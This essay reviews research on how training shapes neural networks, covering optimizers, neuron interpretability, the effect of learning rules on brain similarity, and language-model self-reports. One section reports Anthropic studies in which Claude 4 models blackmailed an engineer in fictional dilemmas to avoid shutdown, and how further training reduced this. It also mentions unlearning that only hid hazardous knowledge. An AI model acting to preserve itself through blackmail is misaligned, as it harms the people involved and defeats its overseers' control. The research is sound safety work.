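Orthonormal's argument also covers artificial networks. Premise 3 is that backpropagation corrects everything that contributed to an error, every time the error occurs. Premise 4 is that trained networks therefore contain little unoptimized structure. Much of premise 3 is true. Backpropagation computes a separate derivative for each weight on every training example, provided a smooth path leads from the weight to the output, whether the weight is one layer from the error or a hundred.

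Many current language models have breaks in those paths. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, and the program skips the rest. A skipped expert gets no correction from that token, even if it would have predicted the next word better. Training can then get stuck, because small changes to the skipped expert don't affect the loss, and only sending the token to different experts would lower it.

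Even where a path is unbroken, the derivative may be zero, or derivatives from different examples may cancel, as when 999 common inputs kept w1 near 1 despite the opposing derivative from a rare input. The optimizer partly determines how much structure stays unoptimized for these reasons.

### What weight decay and Adam change

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, so it clears away weights that affect nothing, which backpropagation alone would leave in place. If it removes 0.1% of each weight at every step, such a weight falls to 37% of its starting size after 1,000 steps and to less than 0.005% after 10,000.

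Weight decay also shrinks weights that are useful but rarely needed. Suppose one step in 1,000 raises a weight by 0.025, the size of a single correction in the earlier rare-error calculation. The decay grows with the weight, so the weight levels off at around 0.025 as long as the increases stay the same size.

Duplicate neurons can survive weight decay. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by an incoming and an outgoing weight, and the task needs a total product of 1. One neuron can do this with two weights of 1, whose squares add up to 2. Two neurons can produce the same total with four weights of about 0.71, whose squares also add up to 2. Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, so the penalty is the same in both cases and does not favor merging the two neurons.

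Adam mainly helps weights that rarely get a gradient. A weight that gets one on only one step in 1,000 learns a thousand times more slowly under plain gradient descent, but only about 40 times more slowly with Adam's usual settings. This is because Adam divides by a recent average of the gradient's size, which is small when the rare gradient arrives. But Adam does little about conflicting examples, so w1 would still settle close to 1 and the rare input would still get the wrong answer.

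Steps that don't shrink with the gradient can also keep a network from getting stuck. The three-weight chain got stuck because its steps became tiny as w2 and w3 approached zero. An extreme relative of Adam moves every weight by a fixed amount, here 0.03, in whichever direction lowers the loss. Under this rule, w2 and w3 hover around zero while w1 keeps falling. Once w1 is negative, w2 and w3 grow again, and the output passes the target of −0.75 at step 64.

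The optimizer also influences which of many good solutions a network reaches. Yu and Morozov cite evidence that Adam often finds sharper minima than plain gradient descent, where the loss rises more steeply, and that these may work less well on new data. They also trained four kinds of small network from 75 random starting points with each of two optimizers, one of which uses curvature. With early stopping, both optimizers gave similar results on new images, but the solutions from the one that uses curvature were farther apart, with higher barriers of loss between them. Networks that perform equally well can therefore differ internally because of their starting points and optimizers.

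### How many neurons a language model needs

One way to look for idle structure in a trained model is to switch off parts of it and measure how much worse its predictions get. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, and set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in each token's chosen experts to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%.

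Developers could not simply delete 92% of the neurons, because the experiment chose the weakest activations separately for each token. A neuron that does nothing in a recipe may be essential in a story. If each token needed a random 7.8% of the neurons, only about 0.03% would be unused after 100 tokens. Real models don't use neurons at random, so some may be idle, but finding them would require switching off the same neurons for every input.

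Results from other models also suggest that extra neurons get some use. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The table gives the results for the four families of *dense* models, which have no experts and run every neuron on every token.

| Model family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
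|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needs a smaller share of them (21.5% rather than 37.9%) but still 20 times as many. The figure for Tigges and colleagues' model also depends on which neurons are counted. They left alone one expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the share of active neurons kept under the same rule rose from about 8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered it to 12%.

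A small rise in average loss is also weak evidence that the missing neurons did nothing, because removing neurons needed only for rare inputs could cause the same small rise.

### Spare routes and crossed wires

If a network has duplicated circuits, its knowledge should survive damage to some of them. In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a language model get a fact wrong. The model recalls a fact through several paths, whose neurons generally represent concepts related to that fact.

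Removing one of these paths can still increase the loss. Suppose four paths each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and the only rival answer scores 2.5. The right answer leads by 1.5, so its softmax probability is 82%. Without one of the paths, the right answer still wins, but its probability falls to 62% and the loss on that token rises from 0.20 to 0.47. Training would therefore keep correcting all four paths, although one of them would appear redundant in a test that checked only the model's answer.

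Some connections between a trained model's components seem to be irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies these connections. The components pass information through the *residual stream*, a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. If the model represents more features than the stream has numbers, the features have to share them, and their signals can leak into one another.

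Suppose a stream of two numbers carries six features in evenly spaced directions. Neighbouring directions are 60 degrees apart, so a component that reads one feature also picks up half the strength of each neighbour. Turning one direction away from a neighbour brings it closer to the neighbour on the other side. Each overlap does harm, but no small turn reduces the total. A harmful connection can therefore exist in a network whose weights all have a gradient of zero, because the stream has too few dimensions to keep the features separate.

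Other leaks have no effect on typical inputs because the features they connect are not active together. Turner and colleagues recall that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, went unused across millions of tokens for this reason. These connections don't affect the loss on that text, but they might still affect the model's behaviour on an unusual input that activates both features at once.

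### Two networks that draw the same picture

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that produce the same output but came about in different ways. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was the output of a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The site made random changes to a network and showed the resulting pictures, and visitors chose which to breed further. Over many generations, this produced networks that draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

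Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures. Every hidden neuron in such a network has a value for each pixel, so its activity can be displayed as a picture. In the evolved skull network, these pictures show an orderly construction in which the two sides of the face are mirror images, and changing a single weight can open or close the mouth. The trained network's output looks the same, but its neurons show irregular patchworks, and changing one weight tends to distort the face without altering any recognizable feature.

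Kumar and colleagues call this disorder a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network computes a single property, such as the symmetry of the face, piecemeal in several places, and entangled because parts of the picture that should vary independently affect one another.

The training loss depended only on how the finished picture compared with the target, so it did not favour an orderly structure inside the network. Suppose one network uses a single weight for the width of both eyes, and another uses a separate weight for each. With all the weights at 1, the two networks draw the same face and have the same loss. If both are then trained on only the left eye, with a target width of 2, the first network widens both eyes and the second widens only the left.

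The duplicate in this example also shows a weakness in premise 3. Correcting everything that contributed to an error can leave a second copy of that error unchanged. The weight for the right eye would have caused the same error if training had tested it, but it contributed nothing to the error that occurred, so backpropagation did not change it.

However, the comparison provides little evidence about local learning. Picbreeder changed weights at random and relied on people to judge whole pictures, which is unlike backpropagation or anything a synapse might do. The evolved networks also had no fixed target, started small and grew, and drew a series of other pictures along the way. Any of these differences could explain their orderly structure. Kumar and colleagues present it as a hypothesis that large models have the same disorder, because their evidence comes from tiny networks that each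 draw one picture.

### How orderly neurons are

Researchers have long suspected that large models are entangled. Many neurons seemed *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. In 2023, OpenAI used an automated method to rate a language model's neurons and classed only about 1.7% as interpretable.

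Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on the cutoff for counting weak activations and on what is considered a single job.

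He argues that the field drew the wrong conclusions from InceptionV1 because the network's design was faulty. He made ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and could then easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer. Before, he could interpret almost none of them. When he trained smaller versions, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated ones.

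Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

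Prediction tests support this picture, with some limits. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% as much of the damage from switching it off as the best possible simulation could. Tigges and colleagues still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

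These results are stronger evidence against entanglement than against fracture. Even if every neuron in a network had exactly one function, several neurons could duplicate the same function in different places, as with the separate weights for the left and right eyes. Studies of one neuron at a time could miss this duplication.

A neuron with a clear job can also reflect the order in which it learned things. Cammarata describes one that began by detecting the letters "iy" and came to detect "diy" as well, then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense given the one before, but a network that had learned the phrase first might have grouped it with something else. If both groupings gave the same loss, optimizing the loss would not favor either. A network of orderly neurons can therefore still have a lot of slack, in the sense that its structure could differ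 without changing the loss, though it has less room for tangled structure that serves no purpose.

### Whether training corrects the cause

In his example of the failed joke, Kokotajlo assumed that backpropagation would weaken the wish to seem clever as well as the habit of joking about haircuts. Backpropagation would change both, but not necessarily by enough to matter.

Let u be the strength of the wish to tease. The wish leads to haircut jokes through a weight v1 and to other teasing through a weight v2, so the tendencies are u · v1 and u · v2. Both tendencies start at 1. Training then penalizes only the haircut jokes, in small steps, until they stop. The outcome depends on how the starting strength was divided between the wish (u) and the habits (v1 and v2).

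| Wish u at the start | Habits v1 and v2 at the start | Haircut jokes after training | Other teasing after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, a small change in v1 affects the jokes nine times as much as the same change in u. Training therefore removes the habit but barely changes the wish, which falls from 3 to 2.98. Once the jokes have stopped, the gradient is zero, so the wish stops changing. Backpropagation sent a correction to the upstream cause every time, as premise 3 requires, but still produced the shallow learning that orthonormal attributed to people.

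Real models sometimes learn in a similarly shallow way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a fault Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes did serious harm to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior across three such tests after different kinds of further training.

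| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI in a similar dilemma does nothing wrong | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests could almost eliminate misbehaviour on the tests, but did not reduce it in separate audits. Training on examples of advice worked as well on the tests with a twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model did better in the audits. The quality of the advice also mattered. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of misbehaviour on the tests rose to 19%.

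Backpropagation reached the same weights in all these cases, so its reach can't explain the difference. The examples differed in which changes would lower the loss. A network may need only a narrow change to refuse to blackmail anyone in a familiar kind of story, but giving good advice on many different dilemmas is harder without a more general change.

Kutasov and colleagues think the fault existed because Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats. They suggest that in other situations the model reverted to patterns from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although these texts were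 not written to resemble the tests. If this explanation is right, an unwanted pattern survived safety training because the training examples seldom triggered it.

Looking inside a network can sometimes show whether an old pattern is still present when behaviour alone can't. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. They also found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired during the original training, so a new behaviour may only require a change in when existing functions operate.

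Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These results come from finetuning, so they don't show how well an unwanted pattern would survive the original training, which is much longer and includes many more kinds of examples that could act against it.

Training can also make broad corrections. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery and yielding to jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits with long conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight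 hours each. These were the best results of a search, so they show more about what training can achieve than about what it usually does.

Even broad training can leave related patterns inconsistent with each other. After Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The gap remained when the training included good answers to questions about values, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed it.

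## Whether the learning rule decides how human-like the representations are

Orthonormal concludes that intuitions about human minds mislead people about trained networks, because learning leaves different structure in brains than in these networks. The disorder inside trained networks isn't enough to show whether this is right, since brains may be just as disorderly. A more direct test is to train copies of one network with different learning rules and compare each copy with brain recordings.

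### Comparing systems that have no neurons in common

Researchers can't match a network's neurons one by one with a person's. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) avoids the problem by comparing which stimuli produce similar activity in each system. Suppose a researcher shows pictures of a cat, a dog and a bus to a person in a scanner and to two networks. For each pair of pictures in each system, the researcher calculates a dissimilarity, usually 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns of activity. It is 0 if the patterns have the same shape, 1 if they are uncorrelated and 2 if they are opposite.

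| Pair | Brain | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Dog and bus | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Cat and bus | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The researcher then ranks the pairs within each system and correlates the ranks. The pairs have the same order in Network A as in the brain, so Network A scores 1. In Network B, the dog and the bus are most alike and the cat and the dog are least alike, so it scores −0.5. The number of neurons doesn't matter, so the method can compare a layer of 32 filters with thousands of points in a brain scan.

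A high score means two systems group the same pictures together, but possibly for different reasons. A brain might group a cat with a dog because both are animals, while a network might group them because both pictures have grass in the background.

### Four rules in the same network

The independent researcher Leutenegger (2026) ran the most direct test of this kind in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*. Leutenegger trained separate copies of a small network with three convolutional layers on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, using backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding or spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), and left another copy untrained. All the copies then processed 720 photographs of objects that three people had viewed during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain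 tissue called voxels.

The network trained with backpropagation classified 75.0% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 57.4% for STDP, 56.7% for predictive coding and 38.8% for feedback alignment. These figures come from one training run per rule, while the RSA scores below are averages over five runs.

| Brain area | Untrained | Backpropagation | Feedback alignment | Predictive coding | STDP | Agreement between people |
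|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1, the first visual area of the cortex | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.051 |
| V2, the next stage | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| LOC, which responds to objects | −0.003 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| IT, a later object area | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.021 |

The scores are tiny because the scans are noisy. Each person saw each photograph only once, and in V1 one person's dissimilarities correlated at 0.051 with the average of the other two. The untrained network's correlation with V1 was as high as that, and every kind of training seemed to make the match worse. In LOC, three of the four trained networks scored higher than the untrained one and the fourth, trained with feedback alignment, was borderline, but no trained network was clearly better than another. In IT, the data showed no clear difference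 among the five networks.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the learning rule. In the predictive-coding and STDP networks, the local rule changed only the convolutional layers, and backpropagation trained the layers that read out the answer. The feedback-alignment and STDP networks also started with weights about 2.4 times as large as those in the other networks.

Predictive coding barely trained the network's convolutional layers. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), Leutenegger measured how far the weights moved relative to their initial size. In the three convolutional layers, they moved 2%, 7% and 0% under predictive coding, and 29%, 90% and 119% under backpropagation. Most of the predictive-coding network's accuracy therefore probably came from its readout, and its scores are weak evidence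 of what predictive coding does when it works.

### The finding that a software fault produced

Before these problems were known, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment Across Biologically Plausible Learning* (Leutenegger, 2026) concluded that local rules preserve more of the structure that resembles early visual cortex than backpropagation does. The paper followed the same four rules through training. After one pass through the data, the backpropagation network had lost 90% of its V1 score, while predictive coding had lost 25% and STDP 31%.

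That would have fit orthonormal's argument well. Backpropagation would be reshaping every layer for the task, while local rules would be leaving the early layers mostly unchanged.

In August 2026, Leutenegger published a correction. The networks used batch normalization, which rescales activity by its average and spread. During training, these values come from the current batch of images. After training, a network should use values stored during training, as the backpropagation and feedback-alignment networks did. A software fault made the predictive-coding and STDP networks recalculate them for every batch of test photographs, which removed the kind of drift in activity that the study was meant to measure.

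| Learning rule | Change in V1 score over training, with the fault | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding | +0.001 | −0.040 |
| STDP | +0.004 | −0.018 |
| Backpropagation | −0.031 | −0.031 |

With the fault repaired, predictive coding lost more than backpropagation. STDP still lost less, but far more than it had appeared to.

Leutenegger points out that filters which move by 2% are unlikely to lower the score by 0.04. The drop therefore doesn't show that predictive coding destroys brain-like structure. The stored averages may have caused it instead, though nobody has tested this.

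### The size of the pictures

Every rule still made the match with V1 worse in the corrected results. But the networks had learned from images 32 pixels wide, and the test photographs were 224 pixels wide. A filter three pixels wide covers about 9% of the width of a training image and 1.3% of the width of a test photograph.

When Leutenegger showed the networks the same photographs at 32 pixels, the untrained network's lead over backpropagation disappeared. Backpropagation scored 0.046 and the untrained network 0.045, compared with 0.023 and 0.053 on the larger photographs. On the small photographs, backpropagation's V1 score was about the same after training as before, while feedback alignment and predictive coding still lost 0.02 to 0.03.

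Large photographs contain more detail as well as more pixels. To separate the two, Leutenegger shrank each photograph to 32 pixels and enlarged it again, which removed the detail but kept the size. The untrained network's lead was 0.035, slightly more than the 0.030 with full detail, so the extra detail didn't cause the lead.

A mismatch with the training images doesn't explain it either, because two larger networks trained on 224-pixel images also matched V1 best when the photographs were small. Leutenegger tested several other explanations, but none worked, and did not identify the cause.

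### Twenty-eight ways to analyse the same data

In November, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (Leutenegger, 2026) cast doubt on the rest of the finding. It repeated the V1 comparison in 28 distinct analyses, varying how to rescale the network's units, how to rescale the voxels and how to measure dissimilarity. The untrained network was clearly ahead in five analyses, the network trained with backpropagation in nine, and neither in the other 14.

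The results were more consistent in a second set of scans, from eight people looking at natural scenes. With the normalization that the dataset's creators recommend, 13 of the 28 analyses favoured backpropagation and none favoured the untrained network.

Much of the disagreement came from a pattern of activity that all the photographs evoked. Suppose the cat, the dog and the bus evoke such a shared pattern at strengths of 1, 2 and 3, and each also evokes its own pattern, of size 1 and unrelated to the other two. If the shared pattern's average strength over the whole session is 2, subtracting the average response leaves it at strengths of −1, 0 and 1.

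| Pair | Dissimilarity with the shared pattern | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.37 | 1 |
| Dog and bus | 0.15 | 1 |
| Cat and bus | 0.33 | 1.5 |

If the shared pattern is left in, the dog and the bus look most alike only because both evoke strong responses. If a network's dissimilarities also depend mostly on how strongly it responds, it can score well without distinguishing pictures the way a brain does. The untrained network's dissimilarities depended more on response strength than the trained network's did. Both networks matched the strength of the brain's responses about equally well.

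In the three-person data, subtracting the average response cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Before downloading the unnormalized eight-person data, Leutenegger predicted that leaving this shared pattern in would give the untrained network a lead there too. The untrained network led in all eight people, by an average of 0.116, and the lead vanished once Leutenegger removed the effect of response strength from both the brain's and the networks' dissimilarities.

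A fitted readout avoids this problem. It uses regression to predict each voxel's response from the network's features, then tests the predictions on photographs not used in the fitting. Adding a constant to all of a voxel's responses doesn't affect the result. The table gives the typical correlation between predicted and actual responses in V1, with each feature map divided into a four-by-four grid.

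| Source of the prediction | Three people | Eight people |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.043 | 0.342 |
| Backpropagation | 0.086 | 0.395 |
| Brightness and contrast alone | 0.106 | 0.417 |

In the three-person data, feedback alignment, predictive coding and STDP also did worse than backpropagation at every grid size. This is the opposite of the original headline result, and I give it more weight than any of the RSA rankings at V1 because it holds whichever normalization is used. The eight-person results compare only backpropagation with the untrained network, so the ranking of the rules still depends on data from three people, one of whom gave very weak signals.

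Brightness and contrast alone predicted V1 better than any network. A single brightness value per photograph scored 0.054 on the original RSA test, matching the best network. Because such simple measurements do this well, V1 is a poor place to look for differences between learning rules.

The advantage of training has been more robust in LOC. In the three-person data, backpropagation beat the untrained network in every combination of choices, although the lead was not always large enough to rule out chance. It also beat the untrained network in a similar area in all eight people. Leutenegger found that the lead in LOC almost disappeared when the photographs lost their fine detail. Learning to classify objects therefore seems to bring a network somewhat closer to the brain's object areas, but the data don't show that the choice of rule matters there.

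### Earlier results and recordings from macaques

An older comparison, in *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (Lv, Gu and colleagues, 2024), found that local rules produced representations more similar to human brain activity than backpropagation did. It used fMRI recordings of people looking at several categories of object. In a convolutional network, predictive coding had a similarity of 0.806 and backpropagation 0.795. In a fully connected network, forward-forward scored highest, at 0.813, against 0.805 for predictive coding and 0.799 for backpropagation. Backpropagation gave the highest classification accuracy in both networks.

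These differences are about 0.01, and the comparison did not include an untrained network as a baseline. Lv and colleagues also measured similarity with the cosine between the two lists of dissimilarities, which tends to be high for almost any two systems because dissimilarities are rarely negative. In the example with the cat, the dog and the bus, Network B has a cosine of 0.81 with the brain, even though it ranks the pairs so differently that its rank correlation is −0.5.

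Electrodes give much cleaner data than scanners. Leutenegger (2026), in *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings Across*, compared the same small networks with recordings from about 100 neurons in each of macaque V1 and V2. The software fault affected this study too. After the repair, a check with one network per rule gave these scores:

| Network | Macaque V1 | Macaque V2 |
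|---|---|---|
| STDP | 0.266 | 0.211 |
| Predictive coding | 0.178 | 0.165 |
| Untrained | 0.178 | 0.152 |
| Feedback alignment | 0.158 | 0.177 |
| Backpropagation | 0.156 | 0.196 |

STDP's lead in V1 is the best remaining evidence that a local rule can produce more brain-like early features. Predictive coding only matches the untrained network in V1, which is expected because training barely changed its filters. But STDP's lead comes from a single training run and 135 images of textures, and the differences between rules shrink when the images are closer to the size used in training. Nobody has repeated the comparison with other ways of normalizing the data.

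### What theory predicts

Mathematical work by Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan, *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks* (2022), suggests that the learning rule can matter a great deal, depending on how much a network's features change in training. When a network has very many neurons per layer, training can be *lazy*, meaning that the weights move so little that the hidden features barely change, or *rich*, meaning that the features change substantially.

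In the lazy case, an error-modulated Hebbian rule learns only by using the last layer's features. Feedback alignment can also use earlier layers, and how much it does so depends on how closely the forward and backward weights matched at the start. In the rich case, feedback alignment changes its features more when the two sets of weights match less at the start. The error-modulated Hebbian rule still does most of its useful learning in the last layer.

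This supports the idea that some local rules leave early layers unshaped by the task. But a network that learns lazily by backpropagation also keeps nearly all its random starting features. So how much of the starting structure survives depends on the size of the weights and how the network is set up, as well as the learning rule.

In *Beyond accuracy*, also from 2022, Yuhan Helena Liu and colleagues compared the minima that different learning rules reach in recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself over time. Biologically plausible approximations of the gradient tended to reach sharper minima than the exact gradient did. Networks trained with these approximations also did worse on new data, and their results varied more. People generalize well, so a brain that learned by such a rule would need some way to compensate.

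However, a sharper solution can be just as brain-like. In 2025, Liu, Guangyu Robert Yang and Christopher Cueva compared recurrent networks with neural recordings in *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?* They tested e-prop, a rule that keeps only the locally available part of the gradient. At equal accuracy, networks trained with e-prop matched the recordings about as well as those trained with backpropagation. The network's architecture and starting weights could affect the match more than the learning rule did.

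The condition of equal accuracy is important. Leutenegger's four networks ranged from 38.8% to 75.0% accuracy, so any difference between them could reflect how much they had learned rather than which learning rule they used.

### Architecture, data and task

A convolutional network has some resemblance to a brain before any learning. Its filters respond to small patches of the image, as neurons in V1 respond to small patches of the visual field. This similarity is part of the architecture, so it is the same under every learning rule.

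The design also affects how much training helps. Leutenegger compared six standard architectures trained on ImageNet with untrained copies. In the eight-person data, training improved every architecture's V1 score, by between 0.005 and 0.057. All six had learned by backpropagation, so the learning rule cannot explain the differences.

Larger networks and richer data seem to matter more in the later areas. In macaque IT, Leutenegger found that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored about 0.25, while the small networks scored between 0.07 and 0.15 after the repair. The ResNet-50 differed from them in architecture, size and training data, so we can't tell which of these helped. But the gap between the ResNet-50 and the small backpropagation network is larger than any gap between learning rules in that area.

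Shared inputs can create a resemblance too. Two systems given the same photographs will have somewhat similar representations even if both register only which photographs are bright. A shared task adds to the resemblance, because a system that has to tell cats from buses must represent some difference between them, however it learns.

This weakens the link between slack and human-likeness. A brain and a network could have different amounts of slack and still group pictures similarly, because their inputs and tasks require it. They could also have equally little slack and group pictures differently, because one is a convolutional network that receives small still images and the other belongs to an animal that moves around.

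### Do language models converge on the brain's representations?

Language models learn by backpropagation, so comparing them with brains can't isolate the effect of the learning rule. The comparison is still relevant to orthonormal's conclusion that language models are internally unlike people.

In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported strong evidence that the internal activity of language models resembles human brain activity. They used the models' activity to predict people's brain responses to sentences. On some datasets, the best models predicted nearly all the variation that was not noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain responses.

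Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued for a more general convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They found that the more capable vision and language models are, the more closely they match in which things they represent as similar, even though one kind learns from images and the other from text. Huh and colleagues attribute this to both kinds modelling the same world. If they are right, brains might be converging on the same representations. But the models also have similar architectures and all learn by gradient descent, which could explain part of the match between them.

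The evidence from brain scans now looks weaker. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) re-examined three of the datasets from the 2021 study. Brain activity changes slowly, so responses recorded close together are similar whatever the person is reading. If researchers split the recordings at random, they test predictions on moments right next to the ones they used for fitting. With this kind of split, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. A stricter split showed that sentence length, word position and simple word meanings accounted for much of what the language model GPT-2 XL had seemed to explain.

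In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues tracked language models through training. The models' match with the brain's language areas rose early, roughly as they mastered grammar, then levelled off while their knowledge and reasoning kept improving. This suggests that models and people represent the form of language in partly similar ways. It is much weaker evidence about beliefs, plans or desires, which are the patterns orthonormal's argument is about. Most reasoning also happens outside the brain's language areas, so a model could resemble the rest of the brain in ways this comparison would miss.

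### The mimic comparison

Orthonormal had earlier likened GPT-3 to a harmless species that mimics a poisonous one. The comparison also included species such as sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately under the same pressures and are alike in some ways. This was an intermediate case between mimicry and the similarity of two humans.

Besides expecting GPT-3 to be alien inside, orthonormal doubted that it would keep acting human in situations unlike its training data. Later, orthonormal thought the argument had held up well and had anticipated the popular image of a language model as a monster behind a smiley-face mask.

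One reply is that text is much harder to imitate than a warning colour. A hoverfly only needs to fool a bird for a moment, whereas a language model's loss rises whenever it misses something that affected the writer's next word, including what the writer believed or wanted. To predict the name a detective announces at the end of a story, a model has to follow the clues. Training on enough text may therefore push it to model human thought as well as human style.

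A model can predict the result of a process without working in the same way. Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The writer multiplied 59 by 61 to get 3,599. A model that reads from left to right is given 3,599 first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which is harder and takes a different method. Orthonormal made the related point that imitating human patterns may take more cognitive power than people need to carry them out.

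So the reply gives a reason to expect language models to contain information about human thinking, but no reason to expect them to think as people do. A novelist can work out what a murderer would do next without sharing the murderer's desires. How closely a model's thinking resembles a person's probably varies. Training may well produce similar reasoning where reasoning the same way is the easiest way to predict a person's reasoning.

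The comparison also fits current models less well than it fit GPT-3. Developers now train models both to predict text and to complete tasks. A model that has to get a program working is under some of the same pressure as a human programmer, which is closer to the case of the shark and the dolphin.

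## Introspection and self-reports in people and language models

Orthonormal's argument began as a warning about language models' self-reports, so the fifth premise, that intuitions about human minds mislead people about AI, should hold best for them. Self-reports are also easier to test than beliefs or desires, because an experimenter can change something inside a model, ask the model about it and compare the answer with the change.

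### The weaker claim

During the exchange, orthonormal weakened the claim and argued only that whatever happens inside a language model when someone asks it to introspect is much more optimized for the final response than human introspection is. Training scores the response, and backpropagation adjusts everything upstream that helped produce it. People therefore can't assume that a model's self-report tells them what the same words would tell them about a human speaker.

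The weaker claim doesn't imply that the reports are false, since training would favour accurate reports if they scored well. But for most questions about a model's inner workings, accuracy probably doesn't improve the score. A model first learns to predict human text, in which people describe human thoughts. Later training often rewards the answers that graders prefer, and graders usually can't see whether a model's description of its internal activity is right. Lindsey (2025) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the training text includes many demonstrations of introspection, from which a model can learn to act like an introspective agent whether or not it is one.

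Orthonormal thought the transcripts fit this account, because people who ask a model to introspect tend to find whatever they were looking for. The commenter compared this to "apparent-success-seeking", a term from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and thought the answers showed a desire to believe the introspection had gone well.

### What introspection may do for people

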